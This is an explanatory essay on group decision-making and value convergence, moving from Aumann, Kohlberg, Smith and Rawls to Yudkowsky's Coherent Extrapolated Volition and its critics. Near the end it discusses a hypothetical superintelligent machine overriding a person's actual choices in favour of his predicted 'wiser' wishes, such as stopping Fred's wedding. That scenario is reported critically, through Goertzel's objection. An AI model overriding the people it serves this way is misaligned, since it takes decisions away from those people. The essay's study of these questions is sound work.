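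Other economists let the group keep a range of probabilities. Suppose Lena thinks the chance of a flood is between 10% and 20%, and Sam thinks it is between 30% and 40%. Under a condition that Danan and colleagues studied in 2016, the group adds up its members' utilities, and each probability it considers must be a weighted average of probabilities that the members consider. The group may not consider a 5% or a 60% chance, but it could consider only 15%. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) adds a condition that limits how much the group can ignore. Whichever probability we pick from each member's range, such as 10% from Lena and 40% from Sam, the group must consider at least one probability that combines them.

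A group with a range of probabilities may have to give up part of its coherence. If it prefers building a flood wall to not building one, or the reverse, only when every probability in its range supports that preference, it may sometimes be unable to rank the two. Its preferences will then be incomplete, though not circular.

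## Would people's values converge as they matured?

Rankings, grades and utilities all record what people value now, but Lena, Sam and Ella may have changed their values in ten years. If knowledge and reflection would lead all three to the same ranking, the council's choice of voting rule would hardly matter, because any rule that respects unanimity would produce that ranking.

Maturity here means being informed, having reflected, and judging for oneself. It is easiest to argue that becoming informed would make people's values converge, since the facts are the same for everyone.

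### Disagreements about facts

Many moral disputes are partly disputes about facts. Forethought, a research organisation that studies how advanced AI could shape the long-term future, gives an example in its essay *Convergence and Compromise* (2025). Two people may disagree about legalising euthanasia only because they expect it to have different effects on society. If they learned what the effects would be, they would agree.

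The game theorist Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that two people can't disagree about the probability of an event if they share a *prior* and their current probabilities for the event are *common knowledge*. Sharing a prior means that they would assign the same probabilities if neither had any evidence. Common knowledge means that both people know the current probabilities, both know that both know them, and so on without end.

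Ann and Bob's leaking pipe shows how people can reach this point. Ann had ruled out pipe 1 and Bob had ruled out pipe 2, so each gave pipe 3 a 50% chance. If each knows which pipe the other inspected, Ann only has to announce her 50%. Bob then realises that pipe 1 is sound and becomes certain that the leak is in pipe 3. When he announces that, Ann becomes certain too.

To prove the theorem, let M be everything that is common knowledge between Ann and Bob, including that Ann's probability for some event A is q and Bob's is r. Any evidence Ann might have that fits M must leave her probability at q, or q wouldn't be common knowledge. Averaging over all that possible evidence still gives q, so P(A | M) = q. The same reasoning about Bob gives P(A | M) = r. Since they share the prior P, q = r.

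Real people may not share a prior, and even if they do, the theorem is only about probabilities. Ann and Bob can be equally certain that pipe 3 is leaking and still disagree about whether to spend their savings on a plumber or a holiday.

### Agreement that rests on a mistake

Learning the truth can also divide people. Suppose Lena and Sam are voting on security cameras that would prevent 20 burglaries a year. Both count each prevented burglary as one point in favour. Lena also counts one point against for every day the town keeps the footage, but Sam doesn't mind how long the town keeps it. Lena has heard that the town will keep it for seven days, so she and Sam both support the cameras. If she learned that the town will actually keep it for 30 days, she would oppose them.

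| | Lena's total | Lena's vote | Sam's total | Sam's vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lena believes seven days | 20 − 7 = 13 | for | 20 | for |
| Lena learns it is 30 days | 20 − 30 = −10 | against | 20 | for |

Lena and Sam agreed only because Lena was wrong. If the town were really going to keep the footage for seven days and Lena had heard 30, learning the truth would lead them to agree instead. Better information removes mistaken agreements as well as mistaken disagreements, and no theorem guarantees that mistaken disagreements are more common. In the deliberative polls, agreement on first choices usually did not rise.

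Better information can even destroy ordering coherence. Suppose Ella holds ESL, which keeps the council out of a cycle, only because she thinks police patrols would mostly protect the poorest part of town. If she learns that the patrols would stay around the shops, she may rank liberty above security and return to ELS. The council is then back in Condorcet's cycle, although no member knows less than before.

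### Kohlberg's stages

Maturity may also change how people reason about right and wrong. The psychologist Lawrence Kohlberg began interviewing boys about moral dilemmas in the 1950s. In the best-known dilemma, the wife of a man called Heinz is dying. A chemist sells a drug that might save her, but charges ten times what it costs to make, and Heinz can raise only half the price. Kohlberg asked whether Heinz should steal the drug. He cared more about the boys' reasons than their answers, and sorted the reasons into six stages.

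| Stage | What makes an action right |
|---|---|
| 1 | It avoids punishment. |
| 2 | It serves one's own interests, including through fair exchange. |
| 3 | People close to one would think well of it. |
| 4 | It upholds the law and social order. |
| 5 | It respects basic rights and rules that people could agree to. |
| 6 | It follows universal principles of justice that one could accept from anyone's position. |

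Kohlberg held that people everywhere go through the same stages of moral reasoning in the same order, although many stop before the last one. He expected people at the last stage to agree, because each would look for a solution acceptable from the position of everyone involved.

Anne Colby, Kohlberg and colleagues reported in 1983 on the moral reasoning of 58 boys whom they had followed for 20 years. None skipped a stage and few slipped back. But only a small minority reached stage 5 and nobody reached stage 6, which Kohlberg's team dropped from its scoring manual. John Snarey's 1985 review of 45 studies from 27 countries found the early stages almost everywhere. Stage 5 was rare, and Snarey found no sign of it in traditional village societies. These studies are decent evidence that people's moral reasoning starts to develop in the same way, but not that this development leads to agreement,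 since almost nobody has been observed at the final stage.

Carol Gilligan, a psychologist who had worked with Kohlberg, objected in *In a Different Voice* (1982) that he had built his stages from interviews with boys and treated concern for rights as more mature than concern for relationships. She compared two eleven-year-olds. Jake says Heinz should steal the drug because a life is worth more than money. Amy says he should look for another way, perhaps by talking to the chemist, because his wife would be alone if he went to prison. Kohlberg's method scores Jake higher, but Gilligan thought Amy had noticed something Jake missed.

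Later research gives little support to the idea that men and women reason very differently about morality. Sara Jaffee and Janet Hyde combined the results of many studies in 2000 and found only small differences. But Gilligan's objection doesn't depend on a difference between the sexes. If a psychologist puts justice at the top of the scale, everyone at the top will care most about justice because of how the scale was designed, so their agreement isn't evidence that people's values converge as they mature.

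### Would fully rational people want the same things?

The philosopher Michael Smith tried to avoid this problem in *The Moral Problem* (1994). His fully rational person has no false beliefs and all the relevant true ones, imagines the options vividly, reasons correctly, isn't depressed or apathetic, and has desires that fit together. This definition includes no particular aim, such as justice or kindness. Smith still claimed that all fully rational people would converge on the same desires, and that if they didn't, nobody would have a reason to do anything.

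Smith thought a reason to help a stranger shouldn't depend on the desires one happens to start with. *Rethinking the Moral Problem* (Smith, 2024) explains that the convergence must therefore include every possible rational being. If all actual people happened to want only pleasure, their agreement would be an accident.

This seems to conflict with the fact that people have different tastes. Smith's answer was that people with different tastes can still agree about what to do given a taste. He prefers beer to wine, and reflection need not change that, but if he preferred wine, he too would have a reason to go to the wine bar.

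The philosopher David Sobel (1999) points out in *Do the desires of rational agents converge?* that this works only for tastes. He borrows a distinction from Allan Gibbard, who dislikes spinach but is willing to eat it if he comes to like it, and who opposes cruelty even in a case where he comes to enjoy it. The first preference is a taste and the second is an *ideal*. Lena's ranking is an ideal if she wants the town to put liberty first even in a case where she no longer cares about it. So Smith needs rational people to agree about which preferences are tastes and to share all their ideals, including personal ones about what kind of person to be.

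Smith's evidence was that moral argument tends to produce agreement and has ended some disputes that once looked permanent. Sobel replies that much of this agreement came from factual mistakes, force, shared religion or persuasive speakers. Smith needs cases in which very different cultures came to agree because of good arguments. Forethought gives an example of agreement that didn't come from good arguments. In 1890, under heavy pressure from the American government, the president of the Mormon Church announced that he had received a revelation against polygamy, and most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

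Sobel also thinks it absurd to make all reasons depend on convergence, because he would still have a reason to avoid pain and to choose the ice cream he likes even if rational beings turned out to want different things. Lenman, in *Michael Smith and the Daleks*, argues similarly that people can hold moral commitments without expecting all rational agents to share them.

### The ideally coherent Caligula

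Gibbard also gave the most famous counterexample to convergence, an imaginary version of the Roman emperor Caligula whose chief aim is to make other people suffer. He has no false beliefs, he reasons perfectly and his desires are coherent, so learning more would make him better at torturing people without changing his aim.

The philosopher Sharon Street uses this case to explain her version of *constructivism*. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* (2011), constructivists hold that what we ought to do depends on what rational agents would agree to under specified conditions. For Street, a person's reasons for action depend on what follows from that person's own values, so the ideally coherent Caligula has reason to torture people. Street accepts this, but observes that he would be very unlike any human being we know.

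One such being would be enough to refute Smith's original claim. *The Intellectually Modest Criminal* raises the same problem with a more ordinary example, Gilbert Harman's successful criminal. Because Smith requires unanimity, a single fully rational person who doesn't want to act morally would mean there are no moral facts for anyone.

It is less clear that Caligula could exist as described. Greif argues in *A Critique of Metaethical Constructivism* (2025) that Street's theory can't do without substantive assumptions about value. If so, calling Caligula's values perfectly coherent may already depend on a view about which values matter. Even if he could exist, that would tell us little about Lena, Sam and Ella, who already care to some extent about one another's safety and freedom.

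### Smith's reply

Smith now accepts that his original defence of convergence failed. He imagines two excellent philosophers, Shinger and Shcanlon, whose names play on Peter Singer and T. M. Scanlon. Each considers the other's arguments as carefully as possible, yet Shinger ends up a utilitarian, while Shcanlon favours principles based on what people could justify to one another. To say that one of them started from bad premises, we would need to know which values are right. But Smith had hoped to learn which values are right by seeing where good reasoners converge, so his argument was circular.

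His new argument starts from what it takes to be an agent, a being that uses its beliefs to satisfy its desires.

1. Some agents are better *as agents* than others, just as some parasites are better at living off a host. This isn't yet a moral judgement.
2. An ideal agent does what it has most reason to do, and would still do so in a wide range of circumstances.
3. Two things could stop it: its own desires might change over time, and other agents might interfere.
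4. These dangers shrink if agents want everyone to have the ability to pursue their aims, and don't want to interfere with anyone's pursuit of them.
5. So every ideal agent has these two desires, whatever else it wants.

On this view, the coherent Caligula isn't an ideal agent after all. Smith also no longer requires everyone to have all the same desires. He now thinks each person may choose how to live, as long as they help and don't interfere.

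The step from 4 to 5 is the hardest to accept. Caligula would be safer among people who help and don't interfere, but it doesn't follow that *his* desires are defective. Smith answers partly by assuming that ideal agents live only among other ideal agents, which presupposes much of the cooperation his argument was meant to explain. He also postpones showing that no rival account of an ideal agent is better.

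Even if the argument works, it won't settle the council's budget. Smith admits that the two shared reasons are extremely vague, and expects that people will need social rules to make them more definite. *The Ethics of Agency* (Smith 2025) likewise derives two principles that people must weigh against each other. Lena could give more weight to not interfering and Ella to helping, which would leave them close to their original disagreement.

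### Is there a single fully informed self?

All this assumes there is a fact about what Lena would want if she knew everything relevant. Sobel (1994) and Connie Rosati (1995) questioned that assumption.

To compare two ways of life fairly, Lena would have to know what each is like from the inside. But some lives can't be known this way by someone who already knows the others. Someone who has lived in a city can't experience a village the way someone who has never left it does. If Lena tries the lives one after another, her memories of one will affect how she experiences the next, so her final preference may depend on the order. If she forgets each life before starting another, it is hard to see how she could compare them.

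Rosati emphasised character. A timid person and a bold one can learn the same facts about life at sea and react very differently, so we would have to decide what the informed Lena is like as a person, as well as what she knows. The more the informed Lena differs from the actual Lena, the less obvious it is that the actual Lena should care what the informed one wants. These criticisms first concerned theories of well-being, but Sobel later noted that such theories closely resemble Smith's account of reasons.

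Suppose Lena would end up with LSE if she studied history before economics, and SEL if she studied them the other way round. If Sam and Ella also have two possible outcomes each, there are eight possible matured profiles. Some may produce a cycle and others may not, so the order in which people learn things could matter to the council as much as the order in which it votes.

### Reasonable disagreement and conflicting values

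John Rawls, the political philosopher behind the maximin principle, wanted a basis for just institutions that did not require people to settle their deepest disagreements, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* explains. In *Political Liberalism* (1993) he listed what he called the *burdens of judgement*, the reasons why sincere and careful people go on disagreeing:

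- The evidence is complex and points in different directions.
- People who agree about which considerations matter may weigh them differently.
- Concepts are vague, so people have to interpret them in hard cases.
- People's whole experience of life affects how they judge evidence and values.
- There are often strong considerations of different kinds on both sides.
- No society can make room for every value, so it has to choose.

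More information would reduce the first burden but wouldn't obviously reduce the others much. Rawls was describing real people living under free institutions, so he didn't rule out convergence among perfect reasoners. But he gives us a good reason not to treat continuing disagreement as a sign of immaturity.

Rawls still hoped for an *overlapping consensus*, in which people with different religions and philosophies support the same political principles for their own reasons. This would be a form of agreement, because their values would support the same choices. Lena might defend a free press because she values liberty, and Ella because it exposes privilege.

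The philosopher Isaiah Berlin thought that values themselves can conflict. In his view, liberty and equality are both genuine goods, but complete freedom for the strong can ruin the weak, and there is no common scale for weighing one value against the other. If he was right, even someone who understood both values perfectly would have to sacrifice something important.

Maturity might make Ella's preferences less orderly. Suppose she studies two plans, one better for liberty and the other better for equality, and concludes that neither is better overall. If the plans were tied, adding a park bench to the first would make it better than the second. But Ella may reasonably think that even with the bench, neither plan is better. In that case the plans weren't tied, and her ranking is incomplete. An aggregation rule that requires complete rankings could no longer use hers. Ella may instead just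 be unsure which plan is better, but further thought might not remove her doubt.

The philosopher Matthieu Queloz develops Berlin's idea in *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (2025). Truths about the physical world have to fit together, so knowing some of them helps us, or an AI system, work out others. Queloz doubts that truths about value fit together in this way.

Suppose the council ought to fund a night shelter, ought to fund a clinic, and can't afford both. This leads to a contradiction if we assume that anyone who ought to do each of two things ought to do both, and that nobody ought to do the impossible. In 1965 Bernard Williams, on whom Queloz draws, rejected the first assumption. Without it, the council's judgements are consistent, but they don't determine which project it should fund. Sam and Ella could then know every truth about the shelter and the clinic and still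 choose differently, without either making a mistake.

### How far could reflection take people apart?

Forethought argues that we shouldn't expect most people to converge on an accurate view of what is good and be motivated to act on it, even after extensive reflection. People today agree that health, wealth and autonomy are valuable, but these are useful for almost any purpose. As technology lets people pursue their ultimate aims more precisely, those aims may diverge. Someone who values pleasure above all might want a future of undifferentiated bliss, while someone who values satisfied preferences might think that future nearly worthless.

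People have also done very little moral reflection so far. The essay compares them to walkers who set off from the same spot in slightly different directions. After ten metres they are bound to be close together, but after 100 miles they will be far apart.

Whether the comparison is good depends on what guides the walkers. If two people each take 100 one-metre steps in random directions, they will typically end up about 14 metres apart, and after 10,000 steps about 141 metres apart. But if something pulls them both a tenth of the way back towards the same place before each step, the typical distance levels off at about three metres, however long they walk. Those who believe in convergence think good arguments pull people's values together in this way.

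The essay gives reasons to doubt that people's values would converge as they matured, whether or not there are moral truths independent of what anyone thinks (*moral realism*). If there are, people may find these truths so strange that they won't want to act on them, or even learn them. If there aren't, nothing ensures that people who start with different values and reflect in different ways will reach the same conclusions. They may differ over how much to trust their intuitions, how much to value simplicity, and how far to let reflection change them. AI advisers could correct their factual errors without removing these differences.

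This is a strong argument against expecting complete agreement, but the essay's standard is very high. People would have to agree closely enough to achieve most of the value that the future could hold, and even two utilitarians might not if they disagreed about which experiences are best. A town budget requires much less agreement, since people who would want to do very different things with a galaxy may still vote for the same clinic.

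### Trading instead of agreeing

Forethought is more hopeful about trade between people whose values still differ. If Annie cares a lot about recycling and Bob cares a lot about litter, Bob can agree to recycle in return for Annie not littering, and both will think the world is better for it. On a larger scale, people with ordinary tastes could have the Milky Way while utilitarians take the other galaxies. Sometimes one project can serve two aims, such as building a society whose members are both blissful and wise.

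Trade works best when people care about different things. Two groups that both value worship above all, but worship different gods, may have less to offer each other than either has to offer an environmentalist. Threats could also spoil the gains from trade. Someone who doesn't care about animals could threaten to mistreat them in order to extract concessions from someone who does.

In the council's dispute over policing and housing, Sam and Ella can trade by adding $30,000 to both budgets. But Lena, who wants no increases, can then offer Sam a $40,000 increase for policing and none for housing, which they both prefer. A binding contract would prevent Sam from switching, but then the result may depend on who reaches him first. If every trade needs everyone's consent, Lena can keep the present budget. Forethought acknowledges that the result of bargaining depends on how much power people have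 and on what happens if they fail to agree. Even when people accept a trade, they may still rank the alternatives differently.

### What convergence would add

If Lena, Sam and Ella all came to hold SEL, they would have more than ordering coherence. Nobody would lose the vote, the agenda wouldn't matter, and they wouldn't have to decide how to weigh one member's preferences against another's.

Ordering coherence needs much less, since it is enough for a bare majority to share the same ranking. A group also does not necessarily become more coherent as views within it grow more alike. The town of three communities still had a cycle, even though the members of each community agreed completely with one another.

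The evidence suggests that people are unlikely to converge on a complete ranking of basic values, though they may well come to share more factual beliefs and rule out more of the worst options. A group can still have ordering coherence without full convergence, either because its members' rankings happen to fit together or because it adopts a rule, such as the Borda count, that always produces an ordering. It can also have judgement consistency if it is willing to overrule some of its majorities. In all these cases, some members may have to accept a ranking that they still think is wrong after years of reflection.

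## Could a group's matured values be predicted instead of brought about?

Ten years of study and argument might bring Lena, Sam and Ella closer to agreement, but the council has to pass a budget now. *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004) proposes that a superintelligent machine estimate what people would want if they knew more, had thought for longer and were more like the people they wish to be. The machine would then act on that estimate without waiting for them to change. Yudkowsky had all of humanity in mind, but the idea also applies to a council.

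### The diamond in box B

Suppose Fred wants a diamond, which is in one of two boxes. He guesses box A and asks for it, but the diamond is in box B. Fred's *decision* is to take box A. Yudkowsky says his *volition* is for box B, because he would have asked for that box if he had known where the diamond was. Someone who knows the diamond is in box B and hands him box A hasn't really helped him.

In that example, extrapolating Fred's volition means correcting one false belief. Other cases require changing Fred himself. Suppose he decides to kill Steve out of hatred, but rationalises it as protecting other people. Fred also believes that hatred never justifies killing, and he hopes to become someone who doesn't hate. If a less hateful Fred would be horrified by the plan, Yudkowsky doesn't count the killing as part of Fred's volition.

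The machine also has to estimate what people would want if they "had grown up farther together". People's values depend partly on whom they talk to, so the conclusions Lena would reach alone are a poor predictor of those she would reach after years of arguing with Sam and Ella.

The diamond is an easy case partly because Fred can check the answer by opening both boxes. Nobody can check a prediction about the matured Lena this way unless Lena actually matures. We would have to trust the machine on such questions on the basis that it had done well on easier ones.

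### Spread, muddle and distance

Yudkowsky used three terms for what can make an extrapolation unreliable or hard to accept. He called them ad hoc and expected to replace them with something better.

| Term | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Spread | The extrapolation has several possible results. | There is a 30% chance that you will want a banana tomorrow. |
| Muddle | The person's wishes conflict with themselves. | You wouldn't want a banana if you got one, but you would complain if you didn't. |
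| Distance | The result is hard to explain to the person as they are now. | Your distant future self values something you can't even understand. |

Taking box B is at short distance, because Fred would readily agree to it if someone told him where the diamond was. Sparing Steve is at medium distance, because Fred might need a long education before it seemed obvious to him. At long distance, the present Fred would find his extrapolated wish incomprehensible, however patiently anyone explained it.

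### When do wishes cohere?

Yudkowsky defines coherence as strong agreement between many people's extrapolated volitions, with little muddle or spread on the point of agreement and no strong disagreement. Coherence increases as more people agree, and as they feel more strongly or hold a more settled philosophy. It decreases as more people disagree, though muddled opposition counts for less.

A group can agree in this way without having ordering coherence. Lena, Sam and Ella could be stuck in their cycle and still all strongly want the town to avoid bankruptcy. A machine that acted only on strong agreement would keep the town out of bankruptcy and leave the council's priorities alone.

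Coherence depends on how strong and clear people's preferences are, as well as on how many people hold them. In Yudkowsky's example, a strong, unmuddled preference held by 10% of humanity might counter a minor, muddled preference held by 60%. Suppose that out of 100 people, 60 have a wish of strength 1 and ten have an opposing wish of strength 7. The ten outweigh the 60 by 70 to 60. If their wish has a strength of only 5, they lose by 60 to 50. Yudkowsky gives no numbers and no method for finding them. Somebody has to put different people's wishes on one scale, which is also the problem with adding up utilities.

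The machine would need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about, because preventing one narrow kind of future leaves far more possibilities open than steering towards one. Suppose there is an 80% chance that our distant future selves will attach enormous value to cheesecake, for reasons we can't understand. Yudkowsky thinks this is a poor reason to fill people's lives with cheesecake now, but probably a good reason to stop anyone from destroying the cheesecakes we have.

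If people's wishes are too chaotic to extrapolate, Yudkowsky says the machine must not guess. It should leave the problem pending and call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down, so that the attempt fails "visibly and safely". He accepts that there may be nothing humanity can be said to want. He would let the programmers try at most a few plausible definitions of "want", without forcing any of them to produce an answer.

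He expects some coherence partly because he hopes that knowledge will remove factual disagreements and further thought will remove poor solutions. He also suggests that love adds up and hatred cancels out. Any hatred between Israelis and Palestinians would cancel out, for example, while the wishes of Gandhi and Martin Luther King, who both loved everyone, would reinforce each other. But hatred also adds up when most people direct it at the same small group. And even people who love everyone may disagree about whether liberty or equality would do more good.

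Yudkowsky changed his mind about some of these rules before he finished the paper. He had wanted the machine's first instructions, the *initial dynamic*, to let humanity choose a better set. But if every change needs broad agreement, people may be unable to get rid of a bad rule, and he observes that the need for compromise is itself almost impossible to remove by compromise. He demoted the rules about coherence and influence to features that a pleasant future might have, and they could stay in the initial dynamic only if they didn't obstruct improvements. Without them, a side that won strongly enough might rewrite the whole scheme, which makes the scheme more flexible but also more dangerous for whoever loses.

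A later restatement, Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)*, returns to the idea of acting only on shared wishes. The machine would do what existing people would want if they had all its information, could consider all the arguments and understood themselves perfectly, but only to the extent that most of them would predictably want the same things. If nearly everyone would want to avoid being turned into paperclips but people would still disagree about pizza toppings, the machine should keep people from being turned into paperclips and leave the choice of toppings to them.

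Arbital also views failure differently. If the method finds no shared wishes at all, even about paperclips, the programmers have probably chosen a silly way to extrapolate and should rethink it. That seems fair when the result is so strange. But Arbital also warns against trying a dozen definitions until one passes, because that one would probably be the first whose remaining flaws were all hidden. It recommends the scheme only for people who are extremely confident they can give an AI a complicated goal, and not for their first attempt at a very powerful AI.

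### Does Arrow's theorem apply?

Luke Muehlhauser (writing as lukeprog, 2011) raised this question on the forum LessWrong in *Cognitive Neuroscience, Arrow's Impossibility Theorem, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*. He imagined that people's extrapolated beliefs had converged, as Aumann's theorem would suggest, but that their preferences hadn't. He still wanted the machine to meet a list of conditions much like Arrow's.

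Muehlhauser took Arrow's theorem to show that the machine can meet these requirements only if preferences have strengths as well as an order. He thought neuroscience had solved the problem, because the brain encodes how strongly we prefer things in a natural unit, the number of times nerve cells fire per second.

As Sen proved in 1970, knowing the strengths of people's preferences helps only if the machine can also compare them between people. Wei Dai objected to using firing rates for this comparison, because he considered it morally indefensible to weigh people's preferences by how their brains happen to represent them. For instance, if Ella's nerve cells fired twice as fast, her scores would double and equality would win, even though her ranking hadn't changed.

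Extrapolation makes this worse. Another commenter, roystgnr, asked what would happen if, once he could modify himself, he first wanted to multiply all his utilities by 100. His choices would stay the same, but he would have many more "votes". If Ella did this, equality would beat liberty by 707 to 606, with security on 216, and Lena's and Sam's values would barely affect the result.

Other commenters doubted the neuroscience. Kaj Sotala suspected it was oversimplified, and Scott Alexander worried that the measurements might record what people want rather than what they approve of. Fred's hatred of Steve shows why the difference matters. Muehlhauser told Dai that he didn't know how to combine different people's utilities and that the problem was beyond the scope of his post. The later exchange about Schmeidler and Kalai's theorem didn't solve this problem either.

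But the machine may not need a complete ranking. Yudkowsky, quoted in the Alignment Forum's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, explains that "coherent" means the machine "should only act on the coherent parts" of people's extrapolated wishes, which may not all fit together, and otherwise keep acceptable options open.

The simplest version of this rule resembles one Sen described in 1969. The machine ranks one option above another only if everyone does, and otherwise leaves the two unranked, where Sen's rule would call them tied. The rule meets all of Arrow's conditions except completeness, so his theorem doesn't rule it out.

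Unfortunately, everyone has a veto, as under Sen's rule. When the members hold LSE, SEL and ELS, they don't all agree about any pair of priorities, so the machine can do nothing about the budget. If the town keeps last year's budget whenever the members disagree, whoever likes that budget best has an advantage.

Yudkowsky's definition asks for less than unanimity, so cycles can return. For example, ten people might rank ten options so that the first person ranks them from 1 to 10, the second starts at 2 and puts 1 last, the third starts at 3 and ends with 1 and then 2, and so on. Nine out of ten people then prefer option 1 to option 2, nine prefer 2 to 3, and so on, until nine prefer 10 to 1. A machine that acted on every preference shared by 90% of people could keep switching between options without ever settling on one. It could avoid this by adding up the strengths of people's wishes on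 one scale, but then it would again need a way to compare those strengths between people.

Arrow's theorem is therefore no objection to a machine that acts only where everyone agrees, but such a machine may be able to do very little. The more disputes we want it to settle, the more we face the problems that Arrow and Sen described.

In *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, Eckersley also thinks that Arrow's constraints may not apply to AI systems. He mentions the assumption that different people's preferences can't be compared and the need to give voters a reason to be honest, though the second isn't a premise of Arrow's theorem. He worries more about theorems in population ethics, which concerns choices that affect how many people will exist and how well they will live.

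Suppose we start with a small population of very happy people, make them slightly happier, and add a huge number of people whose lives are barely worth living. This doesn't seem to make things worse. Nor does sharing welfare out equally afterward, with a small increase in the total. But the result is a huge population of people whose lives are only just good, and many of us would say that this is worse than what we started with. The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius turned conflicts like this into impossibility theorems. Even if everyone in a group shares these intuitions, the group's values still contradict each other.

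Eckersley suggests letting the machine treat some comparisons as uncertain. He proves that in a cycle it must treat at least two as uncertain. The council's cycle shows why one isn't enough. If the machine ranks liberty above security and security above equality, transitivity forces it to rank liberty above equality, so that pair can't stay uncertain unless a second one is too. With two pairs uncertain, the machine is consistent, but it needs some other way to act when the ranking is uncertain, such as asking a person.

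### More than one possible Fred

The philosophical doubts about a single fully informed self also apply to extrapolation. Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, argues in *Coherent Aggregated Volition* (2010) that if Fred's wishes are inconsistent, he could develop into many different future Freds. Averaging them doesn't help much, because different ways of averaging may give different answers. The present Fred might not even regard all of them as himself.

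Yudkowsky answers that the machine should estimate the range of possible results and act only on what they have in common. If Lena would end up with either LSE or SEL, depending on what she studied first, she ranks security above equality in both cases. The machine can rely on that preference and treat liberty's place as unsettled. But the more possible versions of Lena it includes, the fewer preferences they will all share, and someone has to decide which versions to include.

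People may agree more about abstract values than about specific preferences. *How Would an Utopia-Maximizer Look Like?*, a forum post, gives the example of someone who loves pizza and hates seafood, and someone else who has the opposite tastes. They prefer different foods but agree that people should have tasty food. The post suggests that most people's values might converge in this way on something like human flourishing.

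A commenter objects that people act in the real world, where they have to translate the abstraction back into particular choices. The post's author then offers a model with six states of the world, *a* to *f*. One person ranks them *a*, *b*, *c*, with the other three far below. Another ranks them *c*, *b*, *a*, also with the other three far below. Both prefer the group {*a*, *b*, *c*} to the group {*d*, *e*, *f*}, and *b* looks like a good compromise. The commenter replies that choosing *b* requires going back to the details, and that the two could also fight over *a* and *c*.

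Both have a point. A machine can learn from the abstraction that it should avoid *d*, *e* and *f*, which may be the most important thing to know, but not which of the other three to bring about. This supports Yudkowsky's lower bar for prevention better than it supports any positive plan for the future.

### Who chooses the starting point?

Yudkowsky did not want a small group of programmers to impose their values on everyone. But he admits that the programmers must choose the first definition of volition, and that different reasonable definitions might lead to different final results, each the best by its own standard. He accepts this as long as the results are good to live in, and points out that a bird singing outside the programmers' window might also affect the far future.

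That is a fair reply to anyone who demands that the programmers have no influence. But the programmers might well predict some effects of their definition, which they can't do for a bird's song. If Lena knew that a short extrapolation favours liberty and a long one favours equality, she would have a reason to argue for the short one.

The programmers must also decide whose wishes to include. Arbital recommends giving equal weight to everyone now alive, because this is a *Schelling point*, an option people can settle on without negotiating because it stands out. It leaves the dead and non-human animals to the care of the living, who can include them later if enough extrapolated people want that.

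A commenter on the page doubts that equal weight is so clearly the obvious choice. Others might want to count everyone who has ever lived, or every creature whose wishes a machine could extrapolate, or to weight people by their present influence. If the aim is to avoid a fight, the commenter adds, one might expect a scheme that gives each person enough influence that they have no reason to resist. Equal weight would greatly reduce the influence of the researchers, investors and regulators whose cooperation the project needs. Fairness and avoiding conflict can therefore lead to different starting points, though this doesn't show that equal weight is unfair.

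One could instead give each person a machine that follows only that person's volition. Yudkowsky rejects this as a starting point because a collective scheme can later turn itself into an individual one, but not the other way around. He also worries about infants, whose extrapolated wishes, taken alone, might not include growing up to be human adults. His argument is a reason to be cautious about locking in an individual scheme, but people who fear majorities may think a collective scheme could lock in something worse.

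### What happens to minorities?

Yudkowsky concedes that if the extrapolated wishes of 80% of people formed one coherent bloc, that bloc might vote to take away the influence of the other 20%. He still refuses to write a bill of rights into the machine's first instructions. He says that he would get at least three rights wrong if he tried to list ten, and that choosing the outcome in advance would amount to taking over the world. He would allow a *Last Judge*, a person who looks at the predicted outcome and can only approve or stop it.

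Counting how strongly people want things gives minorities some protection. Most people wouldn't gain much from hurting animals in a world of plenty, so even a small group that strongly opposed it could probably prevent it, according to Arbital. But a scheme that lets minorities bargain can also give some of them too much power, as Thomas Cederborg pointed out.

Suppose one person chosen at random becomes dictator if negotiations fail. Of every 100 people, 99 would create a heaven worth 1 to everyone, and one would create a hell worth −100 to everyone else. For each of the 99, the expected value of failed negotiations is about 0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01, so they would prefer an empty universe, worth 0. The one person who wants hell can therefore demand nearly everything in return for not creating it. In a note added in 2023, Yudkowsky agreed that this is more than enough reason not to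 use a random dictator as the baseline for negotiations.

The minority might also be the people who built the machine. Arbital considers the possibility that 90% of people, even after extrapolation, would happily allow the ownership and abuse of artificial people. It suggests a procedure for this case:

1. Estimate the volition of everyone alive.
2. Estimate the volition of those who contributed to the project, and let it accept or reject the first result without changing it.
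3. If it rejects the result, estimate everyone's volition again, leaving out those parts of people's extrapolated decision-making that would ignore others if they had unchecked power.
4. Let the contributors' volition accept or reject the new result. If it rejects this one too, shut the machine down.

This would protect artificial people who can't vote, but only if the contributors care about them. It also gives a small group a veto over everyone else. In 2004 Yudkowsky had said the programmers could have off switches but not steering wheels. The two votes are off switches, but leaving out the most selfish parts of people's wishes looks more like a steering wheel, even if the programmers commit to it in advance.

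### What if the actual Fred says no?

Yudkowsky thinks that in everyday life we shouldn't extrapolate a friend's wishes beyond what the friend would readily accept. If the friend says he has heard the argument and still disagrees, we should accept his answer, because we are bad at extrapolating and too fond of running other people's lives "for their own good". Yudkowsky thinks different precautions apply to a superintelligent machine, which might extrapolate much better and lack our tendency to interfere.

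Goertzel replies that he would be extremely wary of any being that imposed his supposed volition on him and told him it was what he really wanted. He rewrites the story of Fred and Steve as one about marriage. Fred says he wants to marry Susie because she is clever and attractive. The machine finds that she reminds him of his mother, and predicts that a wiser Fred would be disgusted by the match. If the machine prevented the wedding, few of us would think it was helping Fred. Goertzel argues that part of being Fred is finding out for himself that he doesn't love Susie in the right way.

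The two stories have the same structure, so the difference between them must be something other than Fred's extrapolated wishes. An obvious difference is that the killing would harm Steve, who has his own reasons to object. So we can agree that a machine should stop the killing without accepting that it should act on Fred's predicted wishes whenever they conflict with his actual ones.

Yudkowsky offers several replies. He expects the machine to provide emergency help and perhaps a few background rules, leaving people to run their own lives. It would give some weight to their present decisions, and as people matured, direct votes could take over. The machine would have no moral authority, so nobody would have to change their opinions to match its conclusions. If extrapolated humanity didn't want a machine to act on humanity's wishes, the machine would replace itself with something else or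 shut down.

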